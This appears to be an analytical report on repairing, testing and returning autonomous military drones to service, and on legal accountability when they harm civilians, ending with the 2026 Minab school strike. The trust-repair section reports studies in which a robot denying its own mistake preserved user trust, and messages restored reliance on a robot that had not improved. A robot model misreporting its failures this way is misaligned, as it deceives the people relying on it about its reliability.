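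If only one cheap drone has swerved, scrapping it may cost less than investigating. Otherwise, maintainers can replace every part that might be responsible, but they should keep the old parts out of the stores because a suspect compass that passes its bench test may end up in another drone.

Replacing parts won't help if the cause is in shared software. The unit can still guard against the effect, for example with a device that ends the flight when the drone leaves its assigned area. This works whatever the cause, as long as the device doesn't rely on the suspect navigation system. Without such a safeguard, the drone should fly only where a swerve would do little harm. The fault record should also stay open so that someone can connect it with a similar swerve in another unit a year later.

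### Counting clean trials

If a drone fails on a proportion *p* of flights, and the flights are independent, it has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of completing *n* flights without a failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, testers need so many clean flights that a drone with a 5% rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing them all:

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

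They therefore need 59 flights. The number rises quickly for lower failure rates, or if the testers allow one failure.

| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed with no failures | Flights needed if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | about 47,400 |

No unit will fly 30,000 trials to rule out a rare fault that turns an aircraft towards the unit's own troops, so for failures that severe, engineers have to find the cause or install a safeguard.

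The chance that a drone is good enough after passing the test also depends on how likely the repair was to work, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Good drones will also often fail the test. One that fails on only 1% of flights has a 55% chance of completing 59 flights without a failure. Allowing one failure in 93 flights raises its chance of passing to 76%, but requires 34 more flights.

Testers have to choose how many flights to run and how many failures to allow before they start. If they restart the count after each failure, a drone that still fails on 5% of flights will eventually complete 59 in a row without failing, after about 390 flights on average. Restarting the count is reasonable only if somebody has changed the drone since the failure.

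The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble real missions. A hypothetical drone that never fails over grass but fails on 30% of flights over snow would pass any number of tests over grass. If a fifth of its missions were over snow, it would fail on 6% of all its missions. Including 12 snow flights among the 59 would help, but 12 flights without a failure can show only that the failure rate over snow is below about 22%.

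Test results, like combat experience, go out of date when enemy jammer crews find a new weakness or the supplier changes the software. A unit that manages 12 test flights a week needs five weeks to complete 59, so monthly software updates will always interrupt the count. Earlier flights still provide some evidence if engineers can show that the update affects only, say, the video display. Simulators can run thousands of flights overnight, but only in conditions that their programmers anticipated.

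### When a repair needs a new legal review

Article 36, the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons, doesn't specify how much a weapon must change to count as new. The Red Cross's 2006 guide to weapon reviews includes approved weapons that a state later modifies. Read literally, that could require a legal review of every bug fix. The UN expert group's draft, by contrast, covers only significant changes to targeting.

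A practical test is whether the change affects something the reviewers relied on, such as what the weapon attacks, how accurately it hits or how people can stop it. Replacing the program that distinguishes tanks from buses does, but tightening a loose compass doesn't. The snow repair is in between because it changes how the drone navigates but not what it attacks. If tests show that the drone is as accurate as before, including under jamming, a short note to the reviewers may be enough.

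An unexplained fault can undermine the original review, even though it may not legally require another. If reviewers approved a drone because it strayed on only 1% of test flights, and it then strays on 5% of attacks, they should review it again.

Frequent updates make a full review of each version impractical. Reviewers could instead approve certain kinds of change in advance, such as corrections to route planning, and review every change to target selection. The armed force should classify each update, because a supplier has an interest in calling its updates minor. The American directive also calls for senior officials to conduct a new review, separate from the legal one, when a system's algorithms, intended targets or other features change substantially from what they approved.

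### The first missions

A repaired drone should start with easy missions when it returns to service. The unit might use it for reconnaissance before arming it, then require an operator to approve each target, and keep it away from towns until it has flown a set number of missions over snow. These missions also count as trials if crews report every one, including the uneventful ones. Flying only one or two drones at a time limits the damage if the repair hasn't worked.

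Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, make a similar proposal for robots that search dangerous places. They argue that a team needs only enough trust for the task at hand. If trust is too low, the team can give the robot less autonomy, so that the task requires less trust. If the robot suits the task poorly, its operators' trust should fall. Webb and Hunt recommend deciding before the mission under what conditions the level of autonomy should change, and telling the team where the robot may fail. Their framework still needs testing, but deciding these things in advance is sensible when a crew may have only seconds to act.

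A useful briefing on the snow repair would explain that the drone now ignores its camera over snow, that this may make it easier to spoof, and that the pilot should end the mission if radar and map disagree by more than 200 metres (a limit invented for this example). If she were told only that the fault had been fixed, she wouldn't know what to watch for.

Manufacturers often improve drones while crews are using them in combat. Oleksandr Karpyuk, a Ukrainian senior sergeant, told DW in 2026 that Helsing's HF-1 drone had performed poorly at first. The company improved it in response to feedback, and by his account it then hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk.

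Karpyuk gave neither the number of attacks nor the earlier hit rate. If crews hit 11 targets in 20 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 77%, whereas 110 hits in 200 attacks would narrow the range to 48% to 62%. The crews may also have gained skill or picked better weather. Still, soldiers who depend on a drone have good reason to notice whether it is getting better. A 50% hit rate may also be useful against a jammed and defended target.

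### Patriot after 2003

The US Army kept Patriot in service after the shoot-downs of 2003 and tried to correct the software, the crews' roles and the training at the same time. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) describes the Army Research Laboratory's two main recommendations, which were to redefine the operators' role so that they really oversee the system and to develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also wanted more human control and training that included "unbriefed surprises".

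A software package called Post-Deployment Build 6 addressed many of the faults. The Army also tried out a Fire Coordination Center at battalion headquarters, similar to the room from which a warship's crew fights. If it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van. New training exercises included incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classification of a target. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot is not always right.

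Crews completed their training events before the operational test of the new software but did not reach the required standard. During the test they still "shot down" friendly aircraft much too often, in circumstances similar to those of 2003. Organisers rewrote parts of the test to work around the crews' weaknesses. Hawley borrows the term "hollow test" for a test that meets a requirement but reveals little about the system. His team then came under heavy pressure to support the software's release on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later.

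Part of the difficulty was bureaucratic. Managers responsible for equipment had to submit a plan for correcting its defects, but the Army's evaluators couldn't require the same from the commands responsible for training. An Army assessment found that operators needed more training to use the new software than the existing standard provided, so correcting the software alone could not have been enough.

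Some of the reforms were still in place in 2017. Crews had more oversight and still learned to query the system, and the Air Force still controlled Patriot's fire. But Hawley reported that training was not substantially longer and that operators still left their posts before they became proficient. He also reported that mistakes like the fatal ones of 2003 kept recurring in tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. He gives no counts, his account is nine years old, and he was judging how well the Army had followed advice he had helped to write. Even so, the recurring mistakes suggest that the Army improved its procedures more than its crews' expertise.

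### Apologies, explanations and performance

Researchers have mostly studied trust repair by having a robot fail and then deliver a message. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) summarises Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert's analysis of 22 such studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but Esterwood described the overall effect as too small to be practically meaningful.

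Soldiers may respond to a machine's apology even less than civilians do. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed 65 Dutch military personnel and 64 civilians videos of a house search in which a small drone scouted ahead. On the second floor, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the viewer then came upon a thief or a smoking bomb. For half of each group, the drone then apologised and blamed a faulty sensor.

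The apology helped civilians' trust recover but had no significant effect on the military group. Some soldiers later said they might admit to being wrong, but "I am sorry" is not how they talk. But the researchers tested the two groups in separate studies, and a sample of 65 could easily miss a modest effect.

In both groups, participants gave higher trust ratings to a drone that disclosed the uncertainty of its advice with a figure, such as "70% certainty", than to one that didn't, although both drones made the same mistake. Among civilians, the figure also reduced the loss of trust after the mistake.

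Rebuilding trust also depends on the type of explanation. In Kox, Hennekens and colleagues' *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), 44 students followed a human or robot guide through a simulated military mission until an explosive went off nearby. The guide explained either that its sensor had been too weak or that it had chosen a risky route to save time. After the sensor explanation, ratings of the guide's goodwill returned to their original 3.8 out of 5, but ratings of its ability, which had fallen from 4.0 to 2.4, recovered only to 3.0. That seems reasonable, since explaining the weak sensor doesn't fix it. After the guide admitted choosing the risky route, ratings of its goodwill fell further, from 3.2 to 2.7. Crews may therefore find it harder to forgive a drone that is designed to take such risks than one that malfunctions.

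*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) found that a successful delivery was more likely to restore trust than any message was. Sixteen people chose, over 60 rounds, whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it. The researchers fitted a statistical model that treated each person's trust as either high or low. One successful delivery had a 21% chance of turning low trust into high trust, so five in a row would restore it about 69% of the time. After a failure, the chance was 10% with a detailed explanation, 4% with an apology and a promise, and zero with a short explanation or a denial. But when people with low trust steered the robot themselves, their trust never recovered, much like the trust of the Army operators who land their Shadow drones by hand. A unit may therefore have to schedule safe demonstrations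 for its most sceptical crews.

Trust is harder to rebuild after repeated failures. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to try a robot again after one failure, but only 63% after two. *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study, found that a robot lost more trust by breaking a promise than by offering a general apology. An officer who assures crews that a fault will never return risks a similar loss of trust if it does.

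In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a robot arm that failed three times. Ratings fell less when the same failure recurred than when the failures varied, and they were higher when the robot acknowledged its failures. People can learn to work around a familiar fault. But nobody in the experiment had claimed to repair the arm between failures. If a drone swerves again after maintainers have declared it fixed, the repair has failed, and its crew should become more suspicious.

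### More trust than the repair deserves

Most of these experiments count a rise in trust as a success, even though the robot is no better than before. In the study by Mangalindan and colleagues, one of the detailed explanations assured people that somebody had cleaned a smudged camera and the mistake wouldn't happen again, but the robots completed 75% of their deliveries both before and after.

The scoring rules show what misplaced trust cost. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot by hand earned 30. At 75% reliability, letting the robot work alone earned an average of:

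0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

Participants would therefore have scored more by steering every time, and the robot was worth trusting only if it succeeded on more than about 87% of deliveries. When a message persuaded people to rely on it again, they lost an average of 17.5 points per delivery. Denying the mistake was the best way to preserve high trust, and did so 88% of the time. The researchers advise against using a denial to deceive. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denials also made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did, but discomfort may not stop someone from relying on a robot.

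Trust can also return without any evidence. In Kox and colleagues' 2022 study, the military participants' average trust rating fell from 4.19 to 2.71 out of 6 after the drone's mistake, then rose to 3.43 before they learned whether its next piece of advice was right. A few uneventful minutes may have reassured them. Several easy missions could similarly reassure a crew about a suspect drone.

Armed forces can reduce this danger by having someone other than the manufacturer write the briefing, and by including how sure the maintainers are that the repair worked. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone fails on 2% of flights if its repair worked and on 20% if it didn't. Maintainers reproduced the fault in one drone and are 70% sure they fixed it. They couldn't reproduce the fault in a second drone, so they replaced a few likely parts and are only 30% sure. Both drones then complete ten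 flights without failing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the repair worked is now about 95% for the first drone and 77% for the second. The chance of failure on the next flight is about 3% for the first and 6% for the second, so operators told only about the ten successful flights would not know that one drone is about twice as likely to fail as the other.

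## Who answers when a suspect system causes harm

A drone that maintainers have repaired and returned to service may still fail and kill civilians. The operator, the commander, the state and the manufacturer may then have to answer for the deaths, and the outcome for each depends heavily on what people knew beforehand. Whether a court treats the deaths as an accident or an offence can depend on a dated entry in a fault log.

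The UN expert group agreed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", so it stays with people and states. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes two bodies of law that apply. A state is responsible for any breach of international law by its agents, while individuals are criminally responsible only for serious violations.

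An attack can break the law of armed conflict without being a war crime. In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, but the aircraft's targeting system had pointed at an empty field, so they searched by eye for a building that fit a description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed at the right building, but by then the crew was no longer relying on it. The US military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none. It concluded that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict but had not committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to hit a hospital.

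### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

That conclusion assumes that a war crime must be intentional, which lawyers dispute. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires "intent and knowledge" unless it provides otherwise. Under Article 30, a person intends a result if she means to cause it or is aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

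| State of mind | What the person thinks about the drone | Is it enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants it to hit civilians | Yes |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that it will | Yes |
| Recklessness | She knows there is a serious risk and takes it without good reason | Disputed |
| Negligence | She doesn't see the risk but should have | Generally not for her own attack |

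ICC judges have disagreed about recklessness. In 2007, early in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, one panel held that knowingly accepting a risk could be enough. A different panel rejected this in 2009, and in 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case required "virtual certainty". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard in 2003, when it convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of Sarajevo. It held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly.

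The words "will occur" favour the ICC's stricter reading. Every commander also takes some risk with civilian lives, and a vague rule on recklessness could criminalise reasonable risks. But a commander who knowingly uses an erratic weapon seems at least as blameworthy as many people convicted of manslaughter in national courts. Bo and colleagues expect unpredictable weapons to revive the debate over recklessness. They also note that international law has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and that failing to take precautions is not in itself a crime.

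Virtual certainty is a hard standard to apply to a weapon that fails occasionally. If a hypothetical drone hits the wrong vehicle in 5% of attacks, nobody can be practically certain that the next attack will go wrong. But over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one wrong hit is 99.4%. If the drone is operating among civilians, a commander who orders all 100 is practically certain that civilians will die. The Statute defines its main crimes of unlawful attack by reference to "an attack" or "attacks", and does not make clear whether a court should assess the probability for each attack or for all of them together.

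An honest mistake about the facts is a defence under Article 32 if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. The mistake need not be reasonable, although judges are less likely to believe an absurd one. Courts also judge commanders by the information they had at the time, including any warnings they had read. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of needless destruction in northern Norway because he had honestly but wrongly expected Soviet troops to pursue him.

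### If nobody knew of the fault

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a drone to find and destroy a rocket launcher on a road near a village. The drone chooses the vehicle itself, and the operator has six seconds to call off the attack. The drone hits a bus and kills nine people. Investigators later find that its software sometimes mistakes buses for launchers at dusk.

Suppose first that the drone had passed its tests and legal review, and nobody had seen it make this mistake. The operator and the commander believed they were attacking a launcher, so neither committed a war crime. The operator's position would be worse if her video had clearly shown a bus and she had let the dive continue, though prosecutors would have to prove that she recognised the bus.

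Command responsibility doesn't make a commander liable when a suspect system causes harm. The doctrine holds a commander responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Here no subordinate has committed a crime, and the law does not treat a drone as a subordinate.

Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes the state responsible for all acts of its armed forces, but it is harder to establish whether those acts broke a rule. The duty to verify a target requires only what is feasible, so a state that tested the drone properly and trained its crew can argue that it breached nothing. Some lawyers reply that hitting civilians is a breach however careful the attacker was. The UN's International Law Commission left this open in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which require fault only where the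 particular rule does.

If there was a breach, the state might plead force majeure, which excuses conduct that an irresistible force or unforeseen event made unavoidable. A malfunction could qualify in theory, but only if it was beyond the state's control and made compliance materially impossible. The plea also fails if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk. A state that chose to field a weapon that selects its own targets will find it hard to argue that it did not accept the risk of the weapon selecting the wrong ones.

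The ICC can try only individuals, so it cannot prosecute the manufacturer as a company, and an engineer who knew nothing of the fault lacks the necessary intent. The families could sue for a defective product, but American courts give military suppliers strong protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine who drowned in a helicopter, the Supreme Court protected suppliers from claims over a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier disclosed any danger that it knew about and the government did not. Relatives of people killed when the Vincennes shot down an airliner sued the makers of the ship's Aegis system, but a federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 1992 because the claims arose from combat.

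### If the commander ignored a report

Now suppose the operator had watched the same drone lock on to a bus the evening before and called off the dive. She recorded this in the fault log and told the commander, who read the entry and ordered another attack at dusk in the same mode.

The commander can no longer claim that he was unaware of the risk. He still didn't know that the drone would hit a bus, because one earlier lock-on doesn't make another virtually certain, so the ICC probably would not convict him. A court that accepts recklessness might. The risk may have been justified if the launcher was firing on a town and he had no other weapon, but not if he only wanted to keep to the schedule. A court-martial could more easily punish him under ordinary military law. In the United States, for example, negligence can be enough for dereliction of duty.

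The commander might reply that a maintainer had assured him the drone was sound. Miller argues in *Command Responsibility* that commanders have to seek out reasonably available information and can't rely on assurances they should know to be unreliable. Miller, a US Army lawyer, was writing about crimes by subordinates, but the same questions would help a court decide whether this commander's confidence was genuine. The commander could reasonably believe a maintainer who had replayed the recording and found the error, but would have less reason to believe one who had only restarted the drone.

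The operator's report helps her but doesn't clear her. It shows that she tried to prevent the harm, and she could reasonably assume that the commander had weighed her warning against things she didn't know. But she also knew better than anyone what to look for, so if she saw a bus on the screen during the second dive and failed to stop the dive, the report would be evidence against her.

The state is in a much worse position than if the fault had been unknown. It can hardly call the error unforeseen, and a test over an empty field or a second drone watching the road may have been a feasible precaution. The manufacturer may benefit, because the protection in *Boyle* requires a supplier to disclose only dangers that the government doesn't know about, and the government now knows about this one. If the manufacturer receives the report, it still has good reason to warn every other unit that uses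 the same software, and may have a contractual duty to do so.

### If the operator kept silent

Finally, suppose the operator saw the drone lock on to the bus, called off the dive and told nobody, because she had lost a drone the month before and expected blame. The commander ordered the next attack without knowing what had happened.

The operator is now the most exposed to liability, because only she knew of the risk when she launched. She didn't want to hit civilians and wasn't practically certain that she would, so her criminal liability again depends on whether recklessness is enough. Her silence may well be a military offence, but it is not in itself a war crime.

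The commander made an honest mistake, but investigators would ask why he knew so little. The drone had probably logged the cancelled attack. The Yugoslav tribunal held that a commander could have "reason to know" of subordinates' crimes from information available to him, even if he had never read it. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is usually thought to be stricter. But both tests apply only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the ICC doesn't treat the operator's recklessness as a crime, it can't convict the commander of failing to prevent it.

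Her silence protects the commander more than it protects the state, because she is a member of the armed forces and her failure to pass on what she saw is therefore the state's failure too. The state could hardly plead that it did not foresee a danger its own soldier had watched on a screen. The manufacturer would normally have heard nothing about the cancelled dive, but if its drones upload their logs automatically, it may have had a record of the dive before anyone in the unit looked at the logs.

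Recording warnings may give commanders a reason to avoid receiving them. The duty to seek information reduces this incentive, but punishing people who report faults increases it. Manufacturers, by contrast, are tempted to warn of everything. A warning in the manual that the drone "may misidentify vehicles" is true of any such drone and gives the crew nothing to act on. With a specific warning, such as "locked on to a bus at dusk from 400 metres", the crew knows what to test and when not to fly.

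### Refusing an order to use a distrusted system

An operator must refuse an order if she knows that obeying it would make her commit a war crime, or if the order is manifestly unlawful, meaning obviously illegal. After the 1968 massacre of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, American military judges asked whether a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known that an order to kill unresisting civilians was unlawful. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, obeying an order excuses a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and didn't know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The Yugoslav tribunal allowed superior orders only to reduce a sentence.

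An order to use a suspect system is seldom manifestly unlawful, because it usually names a lawful target. To tell that using the drone against the launcher is illegal, the operator would need to know how likely the fault is, what other weapons are available, whether a scout has checked the road and how much the attack matters. The commander may know all of this when the operator doesn't. The same order would plainly be lawful if the launcher were on a barge in an empty sea. An order to release the drone over a bus station at rush hour would be close to manifestly unlawful if the drone had dived at three buses in a row.

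Between these extremes, an operator may refuse an order that is in fact unlawful, since soldiers owe obedience only to lawful orders, but she takes the risk of being wrong. American courts-martial presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so an operator who refuses on a hunch could be convicted of disobedience.

She will usually do better to report what she saw and propose a way to reduce the danger, such as waiting for daylight or having a second drone identify the vehicle. If the commander insists, she can ask him to repeat the order with her objection on record. Even if she is ordered to launch, she still has a duty to call off an unlawful attack. An order never to use the abort control, whatever she sees, would be much easier to recognise as unlawful.

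An operator who reports a concern informs someone who can act on it and establishes when that person knew. The report also lets headquarters connect the incident with similar ones elsewhere, and it may protect the operator later. But it doesn't transfer all of her responsibility to the commander, and it achieves little if nobody has to reply. An armed force could require the commander to write down why he is continuing to use the system, which would take a minute and make it harder to overlook a report.

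### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap", and Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. People deserve blame only for what they could foresee or control. Sparrow argued that if a weapon learns to choose targets in ways its programmers couldn't predict and its commander can't control, it would be unfair to blame either of them for a wrongful killing, and meaningless to punish the machine. He concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting a just war requires that somebody can fairly answer for each death.

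The usual reply is that people chose the training data, accepted the test results, approved the software and drew the search area on the map before the weapon acted. Miller bases accountability on the commander's continuing duties to train the force, investigate unexpected behaviour and correct its causes. A commander who couldn't have foreseen the first wrong attack can still be at fault for the second. Miller would also require designers to build weapons whose limits commanders can understand, whose use they can restrict at least in time and place, and whose unexpected behaviour they can investigate effectively. By that standard, a drone whose wrong attacks nobody can explain afterwards is unfit for use even if such attacks are rare.

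The reply works well for the commander who ignored a report, but less well when each person was only slightly careless, or not careless at all. Suppose that a designer, a tester, a legal reviewer, a commander and an operator each accept a 2% risk that their part of the work will lead to a wrong attack. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is:

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

Each person may have acted reasonably, yet together they have produced a weapon that perhaps none of them would have approved. Bo and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in working out how the duties of many people fit together and when a developer's contribution amounts to taking part in a crime. They think AI's opacity could hamper investigators, while digital logs and audits could help them.

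If everyone took reasonable care, there may be nobody to punish, but that is also true when an ordinary shell has a hidden defect. Recklessness leaves a more troubling gap. In the invented case, the commander who read about the bus is easy to identify and made a conscious choice, yet the ICC might be unable to convict him. States could close that gap by extending the mental element of the crime to include recklessness, a change that would apply to mortars as well as drones.

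Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone", because someone in that role may be blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. An operator with six seconds to spot a bus is a good example. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for certain harms from autonomous weapons even when nobody committed a crime. This would compensate the bus passengers' families, but it wouldn't satisfy those who think wrongful killing calls for punishment.

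### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted at least 156 civilian deaths, according to Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), while Iranian state media have given higher figures. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school was the intended point of impact. If so, the missile did not malfunction. The Americans apparently believed they were hitting an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, so the case is mainly about ignored warnings and bad data.

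Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two unnamed sources attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

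These two kinds of warning have different legal effects. An alert that a file is old gives a commander reason to check it, but doesn't show that civilians are there, particularly if hundreds of other files carry the same alert. Ignoring it looks like negligence, or recklessness if he understood the danger. A commander who had read a note identifying the target as a school would have known what he was attacking, and could hardly claim an honest mistake unless he had good reason to think the note was wrong. If everybody missed the note, however, its existence doesn't prove that any particular person knew the target was a school.

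The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target, and thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The Opinio Juris post finds the war-crimes analysis unconvincing, although it states that both sides undoubtedly committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued more narrowly that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. That is easier to establish because it requires no proof of what any individual was thinking.

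The role of AI is less clear. The Maven Smart System merged intelligence and suggested which unit should strike a target and how, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly listed reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. International Business Times UK described the review under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), which puts more of the blame on AI than that list does. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep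 up.

All of this may be true. Software can work as designed and still pass on an old database entry faster than a reduced staff can check it. Palantir's position would be weaker if Maven had hidden the alerts from its users, but no public official finding establishes that it did.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Cohen reports that an investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it. The military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. One official said the investigation replaced the review, while a source said both could have gone ahead. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. President Trump had told Fox News in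 July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." Without the findings, outsiders can't establish who saw which warning, so they can't judge any individual's guilt with much confidence.

The United States could accept responsibility as a state without identifying the individuals responsible. It did something close to this after bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when its databases still listed the embassy's old address. It paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the building, and the CIA dismissed one officer. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor recommended against a criminal investigation, partly because another agency had given the senior leaders wrong information. Commanders who bypassed warnings about their information before the Minab strike would have a much weaker excuse.
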